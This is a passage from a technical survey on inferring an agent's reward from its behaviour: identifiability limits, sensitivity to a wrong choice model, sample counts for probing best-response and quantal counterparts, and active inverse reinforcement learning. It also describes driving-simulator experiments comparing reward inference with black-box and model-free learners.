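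*Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2020) applies the theorem to a drone testing whether the radar tracking it is optimising anything. The drone's probe is how erratically it manoeuvres. The radar responds by adapting its waveform, which affects the noise in its measurements. The paper represents both as lists of numbers (the eigenvalues of the two noise covariance matrices), and treats the probe as the price of tracking the drone and the response as the resources the radar spends on it. After enough manoeuvres, the drone checks whether the responses satisfy Afriat's inequalities. If they do, it constructs utilities that fit them and uses these to predict what the radar will do next. Noisy observations of a perfectly rational radar could also violate the inequalities, so the paper develops a statistical version of the test.

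The test assumes very little about the utility but quite a lot about the budget. Shops post prices, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues had to derive the radar's budget constraint from the error in its tracking. The test's power also depends on the choice of probes. If the drone's manoeuvres only raised or lowered all the prices together, a radar that spent its whole budget at random would pass, because no bundle bought at low prices is affordable at higher ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also leave aside a radar that knows about the probing and deliberately responds badly.

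### When the choice model is unknown

A learner that doesn't know the choice model has to infer both the reward and how the counterpart acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the learner can't separate the two from behaviour alone, even if it prefers simple explanations.

They describe an agent as a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner covers everything about how the agent acts on its reward, including its biases and mistakes. They then assume that the learner already knows π perfectly, so observing the agent further can't help.

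They start from the fact that every possible reward is compatible with π, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces π. In the payment example, a counterpart that takes A 69% of the time may prefer A by 0.2 and usually choose the option it prefers. It may instead prefer B by 0.2 and usually choose the option it likes less, which is a quantal response with λ = −4. Or it may be indifferent and usually choose A out of habit. Observing the counterpart in several environments doesn't settle which is true here, although it did in the coast road example, where the choice model was known.

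When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns a description of the pair into a description of the policy π, so no pair that produces π can be much simpler than π itself.

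Some absurd pairs of planner and reward are almost as simple as the observed policy π. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always outputs π. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else, and its planner picks the action with the largest immediate reward. A third reverses the sign of that reward, and its planner picks the action with the smallest. Each takes only a few more lines of code than π, so they are among the simplest explanations available.

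Negating both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation also produces one that fits the behavior equally well. If someone appears to want to be healthy and to pursue health fairly well, their behavior also fits a person who wants to be ill and fairly reliably acts against that desire. The second explanation is more complex only by the two minus signs.

The last step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They support it with several observations. A sensible explanation has to specify the size of every bias, for example how far irrelevant digits change what people will pay for chocolate, and why they seem to affect the price of wine less. People from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is rational, and individuals change their minds about it. Nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring preferences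 from behaviour, although many have tried.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this objection and restrict their claim to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. That seems fair, because a language designed around the right answer would assume what the learner is trying to find out. The conjecture is also open to doubt, but the argument depends on it less than it seems to, because even if a sensible explanation were the simplest of all, its reversal would be nearly as simple.

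Another reply is that the shortest program for the policy π may itself work by pursuing a sensible reward. The absurd explanations would then contain that reward inside their description of π, where the learner could look for it. But the learner would need a rule for recognising which part of a program is the reward, and simplicity doesn't provide one.

People do work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions they didn't learn from observation. The learner in the payment example makes one when it assumes that the counterpart likes money. If a payment on B then makes the counterpart choose B more often, the counterpart can't be avoiding what it likes, which rules out λ = −4. Without that assumption, the learner couldn't exclude a counterpart that prefers B to A, dislikes money and usually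 picks whatever it likes less. That counterpart would also choose B more often when paid to, because the payment would make B less attractive to it.

How much this argument matters therefore depends on the learner's purpose. All the explanations produce the same policy, so a learner that knows the complete policy and only wants to predict responses will predict equally well if it chooses the wrong explanation. A learner that wants to help the counterpart could, with the wrong explanation, do the exact opposite of what the counterpart wants. In practice, learners also have incomplete data and use the reward to predict responses they haven't observed. The explanations differ in those predictions, since the habitual counterpart, for instance, would ignore payments.

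### How wrong the choice model can be

Learners assume a choice model, which is bound to be wrong in some respects. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the standard models still let a learner with unlimited data infer an adequate reward. They counted a reward as adequate if it had the same optimal policies as the true one or, under a stricter test, if it ranked all policies in the same order.

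| Choice model the learner assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | None | None (even the right model doesn't guarantee the ranking) |
| Quantal response | Any, if the counterpart takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong λ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

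The quantal model tolerates mistakes much better than the best-response model because it treats the most frequent action as the best one, and many imperfect counterparts do choose their best action most often. But people with systematic biases may choose a worse action most of the time.

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor, except in tasks where actions don't affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate find this surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily. The result only rules out getting exactly the same optimal policies, and they expect a small error in the discount factor to produce similar policies.

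In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between the inferred reward and the true one, after standardising both for shift and scale. They conclude that very mild errors in the choice model can lead to very large errors in the reward. One way this can happen is that, under the quantal formula, rewards are inferred from the logarithms of probabilities, which are very sensitive to small changes in the probability of a rare action. If λ is 4 and a driver brakes sharply once in 10,000 opportunities instead of once in 1,000, the probability changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the inferred reward for sharp braking falls by ln(10)/4, or about 0.58, which is nearly three times the gap in the payment example. A few accidental slips of the driver's foot could have that effect.

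A choice model can also be wrong about what the counterpart knows or can do. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they like walking. Similarly, a learner that merges in front of a driver who hasn't seen it could mistake the driver's inattention for selfishness.

Long-term plans also make rewards hard to infer. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that assumes noisy but otherwise optimal choices assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finishes it after all, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it started. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting,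 a tendency to give immediate drawbacks too much weight, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

A model that predicts a person's behavior more accurately hasn't necessarily inferred their reward more accurately. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could get all of them right, but if it gets a few details wrong, it will predict less accurately than the model with the wrong reward. The wrong reward would become obvious only in a new situation, for example if the goal were cancelled and the person stopped working.

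### What a wrong λ does

The payment example shows how an error in the choice model can stay hidden. The counterpart's true gap is 0.2 and its λ is 4, but the learner assumes a λ of 7.6, the value from some of the human experiments that Wu, Fang and colleagues collected. The learner sees the counterpart take A 69% of the time and infers a gap of ln(0.69/0.31)/7.6, or 0.105. With that gap, its model predicts exactly 69%, so more data of the same kind will only make the learner more confident in the wrong gap.

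The quantal model is supposed to tolerate this error, and the learner does rank the two actions correctly. But predicting the effect of a payment also requires knowing the size of the gap between them. For a payment of 0.25 on B, the learner predicts a share of 1 / (1 + exp(−7.6 × (0.25 − 0.105))), or 75%, while the true share is 55%.

The learner still offers about 0.30, close to the best payment of 0.33, and loses only about 0.001. The error does more harm when the learner has to decide whether to deal with the counterpart at all, because it expects to earn 0.57 per round but earns 0.42. It would turn down an alternative worth 0.50 and lose 0.08 per round.

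A payment of known size reveals the error. If the learner offers 0.25 a hundred times, it expects the counterpart to take B about 75 times but sees this happen about 55 times. The difference is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The learner can then correct both λ and the gap. The choices without payments give λ × gap = ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.80, and the choices with payments give λ × (0.25 − gap) = ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. Adding these gives λ × 0.25 = 1.00, so λ is 4 and the gap is 0.2.

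The learner has now measured the gap in units of money. A counterpart with a λ of 8 that gets half as much reward from each unit of money, and prefers A by 0.1, would respond identically to every payment. A payment of 0.2 would also make that counterpart indifferent, so the difference between the two doesn't affect any decision about payments.

The learner can estimate two numbers from responses at two payment levels, but it needs at least one more level to test the shape of the response curve, for example to detect a counterpart that ignores small payments.

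## Choosing probes and counting how many are needed

A learner that chooses its own probes can find out things it could never learn by watching, but it has to decide which probes to make and when to stop. Most of the theory assumes a fixed counterpart, one that doesn't learn from earlier probes or try to influence later ones. Even then, the number of probes needed can range from a handful to billions, depending mainly on how noisy the counterpart's choices are and how many actions each side has.

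### Clean answers and noisy ones

Suppose the counterpart in the payment example always gives its best response, and the learner knows only that it prefers A to B by an amount between 0 and 1. The learner offers 0.5 for B and the counterpart takes B, so the gap is below 0.5. The learner offers 0.25 and gets B again, then offers 0.125 and gets A, so the gap is between 0.125 and 0.25. Each offer halves the range. After seven offers, the learner knows the gap is between 0.195 and 0.203. It can then keep offering 0.203, which the counterpart has already accepted, and overpay by 0.003.

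Halving depends on every answer being right. If the counterpart makes one mistake and rejects 0.25, the search never tries anything below 0.25, and the learner settles on about 0.258. Accepting 0.125 by mistake is worse, because the learner then settles on 0.125, which the counterpart refuses. A quantal counterpart with λ = 4 answers all seven offers correctly only about 1.6% of the time, because the later offers are so close to 0.2 that its choice is nearly a coin toss.

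Against a noisy counterpart, the learner has to repeat its probes and count. How much each response helps depends on its *Fisher information* about the gap, which is λ²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of A. After N responses, the standard error of the estimated gap is 1 divided by the square root of N times this number. With λ = 4 and no payments, the information is 16 × 0.69 × 0.31, or about 3.4. For the estimate to be within 0.01 of the truth 95% of the time, 1.96 standard errors have to fit into 0.01, which takes about 11,000 responses. (With 2,900 responses, the standard error itself is 0.01, but nearly a third of estimates would miss by more than that.)

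The same calculation for other values of λ, which the learner is assumed to know, gives these counts:

| Counterpart | Responses without payments | Responses with well-chosen payments |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal, λ = 4 | 11,200 | 9,600 |
| Quantal, λ = 16 | 4,000 | 600 |
| Quantal, λ = 50 | 340,000 | 61 |
| Best response | No number is enough | 7 |

Without payments, the learner can measure the gap only from how often the counterpart chooses the worse option, B. Some noise therefore helps, but a counterpart with λ = 50 chooses B only once in about 22,000 choices, and a best responder never does. With payments, less noise is always better. The counts for quantal counterparts in the last column assume payments of about 0.2, and a learner that doesn't know the gap must first find payments in that range.

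At λ = 4, choosing the payment carefully reduces the number of responses needed by only about 15%. Avoiding a bad choice matters more, since a learner that always offered 1 would need about 64,000 responses.

### Mapping a best responder

In the general problem, the leader has m actions and commits to a probability for each, as when a ranger divides patrols between m sites. The follower sees the commitment and picks one of n actions. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) describes how the follower's choices divide the possible commitments into *best-response regions*, each containing the commitments that draw the same response. With two leader actions, the commitments form a line and the regions are intervals. With three, they form a triangle divided into polygons. The borders are straight because the follower's expected reward is an average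 weighted by the leader's probabilities.

A leader that knows all the regions doesn't need to know the follower's reward. It can solve a linear program to find its best commitment within each region, then pick the best of these.

Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala showed how to find the borders in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (2009). The leader takes two commitments that draw different responses and repeatedly halves the line between them until it reaches a border. It then draws a small shape around that point, a triangle if there are three leader actions, and searches between pairs of corners in the same way to find more points on the same border. With m − 1 further points, it can work out where the whole border lies.

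According to Bacchiocchi and colleagues, the number of queries this method needs can grow exponentially with m and with L, the number of bits needed to write the payoffs. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng and colleagues, 2019) made the growth polynomial in L. The count is still exponential in m or n, but polynomial if either is fixed. Peng and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case.

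Peng and colleagues' algorithm keeps an outer estimate of each region, shrinks it whenever it finds a border, and tests the corners of what remains. The number of corners can be a problem, because a region can have up to (n + m)! / (n! m!) of them, where n and m are the numbers of actions available to the two sides. That is 20 if each side has three actions and 184,756 if each has ten, but only 1,771 if the leader has twenty and the follower three.

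The algorithm also relies on several assumptions, including that no region is extremely small and that an indifferent follower breaks ties in whatever way the algorithm needs. Bacchiocchi and colleagues remove these assumptions, and the number of probes still grows in the same way. They test a point just inside a corner rather than the corner itself, where the follower may be indifferent.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues also found a problem with choosing commitments at random. A random commitment can land so close to a border that halving takes an enormous number of steps to separate the two. Peng and colleagues' algorithm can therefore need exponentially many queries even when its assumptions hold. Bacchiocchi and colleagues avoid this by limiting how many digits a commitment can have, and accept some chance that the algorithm won't finish.

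### What a noisy follower gives away

The exponential growth disappears against a quantal follower. Wu and colleagues first suppose that the leader can see the follower's mixed strategy, meaning the exact probability of each response. They prove that observing m of these mixed strategies is then enough, however many actions the follower has.

The proof comes down to counting unknowns. For a commitment x, the follower's probabilities give the difference in its expected reward between any two responses b and b′:

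ln(P(b | x) / P(b′ | x)) / λ = Σ_a x(a) [R(a, b) − R(a, b′)]

Each commitment provides n − 1 independent differences. The follower's reward has m × n entries, but only m × (n − 1) differences affect its behaviour, since strategically equivalent rewards produce the same responses. With m linearly independent commitments, the leader has as many equations as unknowns. A best responder's choice, by contrast, reveals only which response has the highest expected reward.

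A real leader sees single actions rather than probabilities. Wu and colleagues show that to learn the reward differences to precision ε, with probability δ of failure, it then needs on the order of

m log(mn/δ) / (ρε²)

carefully chosen queries. The number ρ depends on how noisy the follower is and is typically about 1/n. The next table compares how the two problems grow, using ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 1/n, and leaving out constants.

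| Actions on each side | Most corners a best-response region can have | Sampled quantal responses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 4,700 |
| 10 | 185,000 | 76,000 |
| 20 | 138 billion | 360,000 |

The columns show counts of different things, so only their growth is comparable. In small games, a best responder still takes far fewer probes to learn about, as in the payment example.

The extra information matters because a noisy follower sometimes takes actions that a best responder never would. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the follower has two actions, which are always worth 0.9 and 1 to it. The leader also has two actions. The first gives the leader 100 if the follower takes its worse action and 0.9 if it takes its better one, while the second gives −99 and 1.1. Against a best responder, the leader should choose the second action. But a follower with λ = 4 takes its worse action 40% of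 the time, so the second action gives the leader about −39 on average and the first gives about 41.

All of this assumes the leader knows λ, because extra responses don't correct the errors that a wrong λ causes. The count rises as ρ falls because the leader has to see a rare response several times to estimate its probability.

### Choosing probes by expected information

In a sequential task, one probe can reveal something about several parts of the reward, and the learner can't afford to try them all thousands of times. A common approach is to pick the probe that is expected to provide the most information. The learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards, such as the posterior in Bayesian IRL. For each possible probe, it predicts the response under each candidate reward and computes

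expected information = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits and is 1 for a fair coin toss. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the response. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the reward, which is the part a response can reduce.

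Suppose the gap in the payment example is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. A best responder's response to any payment between those values reveals the gap, which gives exactly 1 bit of information. Its response to a payment outside that range gives none. If the counterpart instead has λ = 4, its response gives 0.028 bits for a payment of 0.2, 0.024 bits for no payment, and only 0.004 bits for a payment of 1.

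Leaving out the second term can stop a learner from learning anything. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) show this in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a method that asks for demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. They tested it in a grid world containing a "jail" that the agent can never leave. All actions in the jail are equally good, so the expert acts at random there. The method asked for demonstrations from the jail every time because the expert's actions were least predictable there, even though they reveal nothing about its reward.

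### Probing drivers

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State*, applied this kind of probing to driving. Most earlier methods estimated a person's goals or preferences only by observing them. Sadigh and colleagues had the car plan actions that would clarify the person's internal state, such as nudging into a human driver's lane to test their driving style. This worked significantly better than passive estimation in simulations and in a study with human users.

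*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports that a probing car also did better overall than a passive learner, though only in simulation and with a model of the human that didn't change in response to the car. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends active probing from individuals to groups.

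### How many demonstrations an apprentice needs

In active inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner typically chooses a situation and asks an expert to demonstrate how to act in it. Early methods chose situations by rules of thumb, which can fail in ways that are not obvious. Lopes and colleagues, who introduced active IRL in 2009, chose the state where the learner was most uncertain about the expert's action probabilities.

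Bajgar and colleagues give a two-state counterexample. In the first state, the second action has a reward of 1 and the first has a reward of either 5 or 7, so the learner knows which action is better but not by how much. In the second state, it doesn't know which action is better. Lopes and colleagues' rule scores the first state higher, at 1 bit to 0.86, although the learner already knows what to do there. A demonstration in that state would also hardly help the learner tell the two possible rewards apart, because with λ = 2 the expert would take the better action 99.97% of the time if its reward were 5 and 99.999% if it were 7.

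Bajgar and colleagues instead measure information about the mistakes of the learner, which will later do the expert's task itself. For each state and each alternative action, they classify the learner's current choice as correct, approximately correct or incorrect, according to how much reward it gives up. The learner requests the demonstration expected to provide the most information about these labels. It stops when its policy is *probably approximately correct* (PAC), meaning that it is at least 1 − δ certain that the policy is within ε of the best possible.

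They prove a limit on how many demonstrations this takes. If no policy meets the standard yet, there must be at least one state where the apprentice might be making a serious mistake. The expert would behave differently there depending on whether the apprentice is right, so a demonstration from that state provides at least some minimum amount of information. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can't go on gaining that much forever. With S states and A actions, the expected number of demonstrations is at most

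4hA²(A − 1)³S / (δ(1 − e^(−λ(1−γ)ε))²)

where γ is the discount factor and h, the initial uncertainty, is at most ln(3) × SA(A − 1).

This was the first such guarantee for active IRL with an imperfect expert, but it is far too loose for planning how many demonstrations to collect. For 100 states, four actions, λ = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it gives a bound of about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. A variant of the method gives more weight to states that the apprentice visits often. In experiments on a grid of 100 states with two possible starting points, it met the same standard after about 50 single-action demonstrations.

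In that experiment, the variant did better than a method that sought information about the reward itself. When the apprentice could start anywhere on a smaller grid, the two methods performed about equally well. It makes sense that the difference depends on the starting points, because a learner that visits only part of the grid doesn't need to know the reward elsewhere.

### Learning enough to choose a commitment

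Unlike an apprentice, which adopts the expert's reward, a learner with its own reward needs to know how the counterpart will respond to the commitments the learner might choose. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study when observed behaviour is enough to choose a commitment well. Their criterion, *strategic identifiability*, requires that a commitment that is optimal under the inferred reward be nearly optimal under the true one. This is weaker than requiring the learner to recover the reward, because strategically equivalent rewards have the same optimal commitment.

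Watching a counterpart respond to one fixed policy can fail even this weaker test. As in the stag hunt, a counterpart that can't see each move reveals only its average preference. Suppose the learner has always played X and Y equally often and earns 1 whenever the counterpart takes B. The counterpart has λ = 4 and prefers A by 0.2 on average. It may prefer A by 0.6 when the learner plays X and B by 0.2 when the learner plays Y, or the other way round.

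If the first explanation is right, the learner should always play Y, which would get it B 69% of the time. If the second is right, always playing Y would get it B only 8% of the time. Ten rounds of playing Y would usually be enough to tell which is right.

In this example, a better fixed policy would have been enough, but Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no fixed policy is enough. In those games, whichever fixed policy the learner chooses and however long it watches, the probability that its decision loss falls below a certain level is at most one half.

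Their remedy is to keep changing the commitment. They assume that the counterpart's reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that λ is known. The learner repeats four steps:

1. Find the weights that make all the responses so far most likely.
2. For each possible commitment, use those weights to compute the Fisher information of the next response.
3. Choose the commitment that adds the most information where the learner has the least.
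4. Observe one response and start again.

For a single weight and two responses, the Fisher information has the same form as in the payment example, λ²p(1 − p). With several weights it becomes a matrix, because a response can be informative about some combinations of weights but not others.

After K such rounds, the decision loss is at most on the order of d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that in some games no method can do better than order √(d/K), so the dependence on K cannot be improved. Halving the loss therefore takes four times as many responses.

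The learner needs fewer responses to reduce its loss in easier problems. In the payment example with a quantal counterpart, the learner's earnings are nearly flat around the best payment, so its loss falls with the square of the error in its estimate of the gap. Halving the loss then takes only about twice as many responses. In the worst-case games, the loss is proportional to the error.

The guarantee also requires a warm-up, during which the learner follows a schedule of commitments fixed in advance, so that its first estimates are good enough to guide its choices. The length of the warm-up is on the order of

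λS e^(2λS) nd²

where S is a limit on the size of the weights. For λ = 4, S = 1, five follower actions and ten features, that is about six million responses. For λ = 8, it is about 36 billion. The warm-up grows so quickly because a less noisy counterpart takes its worse actions extremely rarely, and the proof has to allow for the case in which those actions matter. Bergerault and colleagues note that the algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up or none.

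Bergerault and colleagues tested their active method on a simulated anti-poaching task, in which rangers choose where to patrol and a poacher responds. The alternatives included a new random patrol policy every round, one random policy used throughout, and several methods that learned from a poacher and ranger already in equilibrium. The active method roughly matched or beat all of them over 50 runs. Reward estimates trained on 1,600 poacher actions also carried over to rangers with different objectives. The simulated poacher followed the quantal model that the learner assumed, so the test doesn't show how the method would handle a real poacher. The theory covers only one-off games repeated many times, and they describe games in which actions have lasting consequences as an open problem.

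### Choosing the environment

In sequential tasks, watching an agent in two sufficiently different environments can identify its reward up to a constant. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which environments to use when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their learner chooses from a fixed list of environments that share a reward but differ in their transition probabilities, such as a driving simulator with different road conditions. The goal is to infer a reward that leads to good policies in all of them.

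The learner first goes through the listed environments in order until its reward estimate is reliable. It then picks the environment with the largest information gain. The gain is high when behaviour there depends on parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. Those parts are the most likely to cause bad decisions in that environment, so the learner can also use information gain to find where its estimate is weakest.

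After the warm-up, the worst loss across the list shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and the rate doesn't depend on how many environments are on the list. A learner that kept cycling through the list would waste most of its demonstrations if many of the environments were near-duplicates. The guarantee also covers environments not on the list, except for any part of the reward that no listed environment reveals.

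Villin and colleagues tested this on randomly generated tasks with 20 states, using lists of ten environments. The environments in "uniform" lists all differed by about the same amount, while "arbitrary" lists contained some that were similar and others that were isolated. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss across 1,000 new environments. The losses shown here are multiplied by 100.

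| How the learner chose environments | Uniform list | Arbitrary list |
|---|---|---|
| By information gain from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| In turn, then by information gain | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Where its current estimate seemed likely to do worst | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| In turn throughout | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One environment throughout | 18.2 | 24.4 |

With the uniform lists, nearly all the benefit came from using more than one environment, and choosing them carefully added little, but the choice mattered much more with the arbitrary lists. In a further test with 100 mazes, choosing by information gain from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with a warm-up, which the theory covers, caught up after about 60.

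The learner often chose mazes that had no solution. When the expert can't reach any goal, it wanders at random, which shows that all the places it can reach are equally good.

These results depend on an expert who will demonstrate in any environment and already knows how to behave in each one. Another driver, however, needs time to adjust when the learner's policy changes. All the experiments in this study used simulated experts in small tasks.

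### What a probe costs

Most of these methods count all probes equally, but in the payment example some probes reduce the learner's earnings more than others. During the seven offers that find a best responder's gap, the learner earns about 2.83 in total, compared with about 5.60 if it had known the gap.

The last offers are the least worthwhile. After six offers, the learner knows that the counterpart accepts 0.203 and that the gap is above 0.188. Trying 0.195 has about an even chance of success. Success saves 0.008 in every later round, while failure loses about 0.80 once, so the seventh offer is worth making only if at least 100 or so rounds remain.

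Expected information doesn't measure how much the learner earns from a probe or how much harm the probe might cause. If a best responder's gap is either 0.1 or 0.3, payments of 0.11 and 0.29 are equally informative, but the learner earns 0.89 if the counterpart accepts 0.11 and only 0.71 if it accepts 0.29. On the road, a harmless response and a near-collision might be equally informative about the other driver.

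The counterpart may not notice the probe. In a driving-simulator study, *In the driver's mind* (2024), people decided whether to overtake while an oncoming automated vehicle changed its speed slightly to influence them. Even the strong nudges, in which it braked at 5 m/s² for two seconds, had no significant effect on what people decided or how quickly. The study suggests that drivers may not have perceived the change, either because people judge speed poorly at long range or because the simulator's picture wasn't sharp enough.

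An unnoticed probe can mislead a learner that assumes its counterpart saw it. Suppose the quantal counterpart notices a payment of 0.4 only half the time. It takes B 69% of the time when it notices and 31% when it doesn't, so it takes B 50% of the time overall. A learner that assumes the counterpart always notices will infer a gap of 0.4, twice the true value.

Albrecht and Stone warn that probing may also change the counterpart's behaviour in unintended ways, and they list safe exploration among the field's open problems. Researchers designing ordinary experiments usually know in advance what they will give up to run an experiment and what outcomes are possible, but a learner probing another agent often knows neither, because the effects may appear much later.

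*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) addresses a case where probes are slow and the person gradually changes. Its method is for devices such as powered exoskeletons, which can learn what a user values only by having them try different settings. Each trial shows only whether the user prefers the new setting to the last one. Users also learn to move with the device, so the same setting can have different effects later. In the paper's simulations, each query takes two minutes and users are 95% adapted after 200 queries, or 400 minutes. To account for this adaptation, the learner gives recent trials more weight when predicting a setting's effects. It still assumes that the user's preferences stay the same.

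### Planning several probes ahead

In principle, the learner can weigh the price of a probe against its benefit by calculating its *value of information*, which is how much better the learner expects to do by acting after the response than by acting now. Take the best responder whose gap is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, and suppose T rounds remain. An offer just over 0.3 is always accepted and earns 0.7T in total. The learner could instead start with an offer just over 0.1. If the counterpart accepts, the learner earns 0.9 in every round. If not, it loses one round and then earns 0.7 in each of the rest. On average this comes to

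½ × 0.9T + ½ × 0.7(T − 1) = 0.8T − 0.35

which is better whenever T is at least 4. As in an assistance game, the learner needs no separate reason to probe.

To do this exactly, the learner has to consider every probe, every response to it, the best next probe after each response, and so on. Eleven possible payments and two responses make 22 combinations per round, which gives about 5 million sequences over five rounds and about 27 trillion over ten. If the counterpart is fixed, the learner can merge many of these sequences, because the responses don't depend on the order of the offers. If the counterpart remembers earlier rounds, or if its actions change what is possible later, the order matters and most of the sequences remain distinct. Albrecht and Stone describe existing look-ahead methods as intractable in complex settings for this reason.

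Planners usually take the shortcut of looking only one probe ahead, which can undervalue probes that are useful only in combination. Suppose a car's planner estimates a 10% chance that the driver behind is willing to yield, and the car will merge only if that chance is above 70%. A small nudge draws a friendly response three times as often from a willing driver as from an unwilling one. One friendly response raises the probability to 25%, a second to 50% and a third to 75%. Since no single response can change the car's decision, a planner that looks one nudge ahead assigns the nudge no value and never tries it.

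Scoring probes by information instead of by their effect on the next decision avoids this problem, since the first nudge is informative even if it doesn't change that decision. Park and Collins combine this scoring with looking one step ahead. For each setting they might try, they predict the possible results and answers, update their models for each, and measure how much uncertainty would remain about which other settings the user would prefer. Even one step takes too much computation to do exactly, so they consider only a shortlist of settings and a sample of possible results. In tests with 30 simulated users, their method needed significantly fewer trials to learn preferences than methods based on immediate information gain.

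## Experiments that compare the approaches on one task

Theoretical sample counts are hard to compare across approaches because each result assumes its own kind of counterpart and standard of success. An experiment can keep both the same and vary only the approach, but very few do this for all three. Swamy and colleagues believed that their driving study, released in 2019 and revised by 2020, was the first. Its evidence is early because the neural networks are small and the "human" driver is a program.

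### The merging experiment

The task is the merge past two trucks from the opening example, except that the human driver may start in either the left or the middle lane. The learner earns the most reward by merging in front of the driver, who then slows down to make room.

The simulated driver plans five steps ahead and has access to the learner's plan, and its reward depends on exactly the features that the reward-inferring learner assumes. The first test therefore shows how much reward inference helps when the learner's model of the driver's choices is correct.

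| Method | What it learns | Data about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inference | Weights on the driver's features | Recordings of the driver near a car at constant speed |
| Black box, recorded data | A network that predicts the driver's actions | The same kind of recordings |
| Black box, own data | The same | Interactions collected while planning with its current predictor |
| Black box, ideal data | The same | Its own interactions, plus some from a car that already plans with the true driver model |
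| Model-free (PPO) | A policy for the learner's car | Its own trial and error |

The first four methods also started with recordings of the driver alone on the road and a model of how cars respond to steering and acceleration. PPO had to learn these responses from experience.

Reward inference did better before it had any data on how the driver reacts to other cars. At that point, the reward model and the network made almost the same predictions, but those predictions changed differently with the learner's plan. The network had been trained only on data from a driver alone, so its predictions hardly depended on what the learner did, and letting the driver pass seemed to be the best plan. The reward model included a penalty for being close to another car, so it predicted that the driver would make room.

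Recordings of a driver alone can't show how much that driver minds being close to another car, so the weight on closeness presumably came out above zero because of where the fitting started. Swamy and colleagues accept that, with a different starting point and no reactions in the later recordings, reward inference would have done as badly as the ordinary black-box methods. Part of its lead therefore came from correctly assuming, rather than learning from data, that drivers avoid collisions.

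Recordings of the driver near another car further improved the reward learner, but the same kind of data didn't improve the black-box learner. The recorded driver reacted only mildly to a car at constant speed, and the network couldn't extrapolate from that to the stronger reaction a merge would cause.

Letting the black-box learner collect its own data didn't help either. It began by predicting that the driver wouldn't react, so it never tried to merge ahead and never collected data that could correct the prediction. The learner in the payment example that never offers payments has the same problem.

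With ideal data, the black-box learner caught up with reward inference but needed about ten times as much data. It may not have caught up fully, because Swamy and colleagues also describe it as waiting, on average, for the driver to pass before merging. A real car couldn't collect such data without already knowing how the driver behaves, although recordings of people merging in front of each other might be a substitute.

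PPO needed several orders of magnitude more data than the other methods and still performed much worse. It had to learn precise control of the car by adding random noise to its actions, which is a poor way to discover a tight merge and a handicap unrelated to the other driver. However, in the first version of the study, Swamy and colleagues let PPO practise on an empty road without counting those samples, and this made little difference.

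### Drivers who break the assumptions

Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated driver in eight ways, so that the reward learner's assumptions were wrong. They left PPO out because it had performed so much worse than the other methods. They had tested seven of these drivers on a different task in the first version, and the last column gives those results.

| Altered driver | Change | Ahead with plenty of data, first version |
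|---|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Can't see cars in its blind spots | Reward inference |
| Lane prediction | Swerves away if the learner angles towards its lane | Reward inference |
| Myopic | Plans one step ahead instead of five | Black box, from about 500 samples |
| Non-isotropic distance | Minds closeness more in some directions than others | Black box, from about 900 samples |
| Bounded controls | Can accelerate and turn only half as sharply | Reward inference |
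| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in its blind spot | Reward inference |
| Panicking | Has the same limits, and stops dead if a car is close behind | Black box, by a wide margin |
| Aggressive | Tries to stay in front of the learner's car | Not tested |

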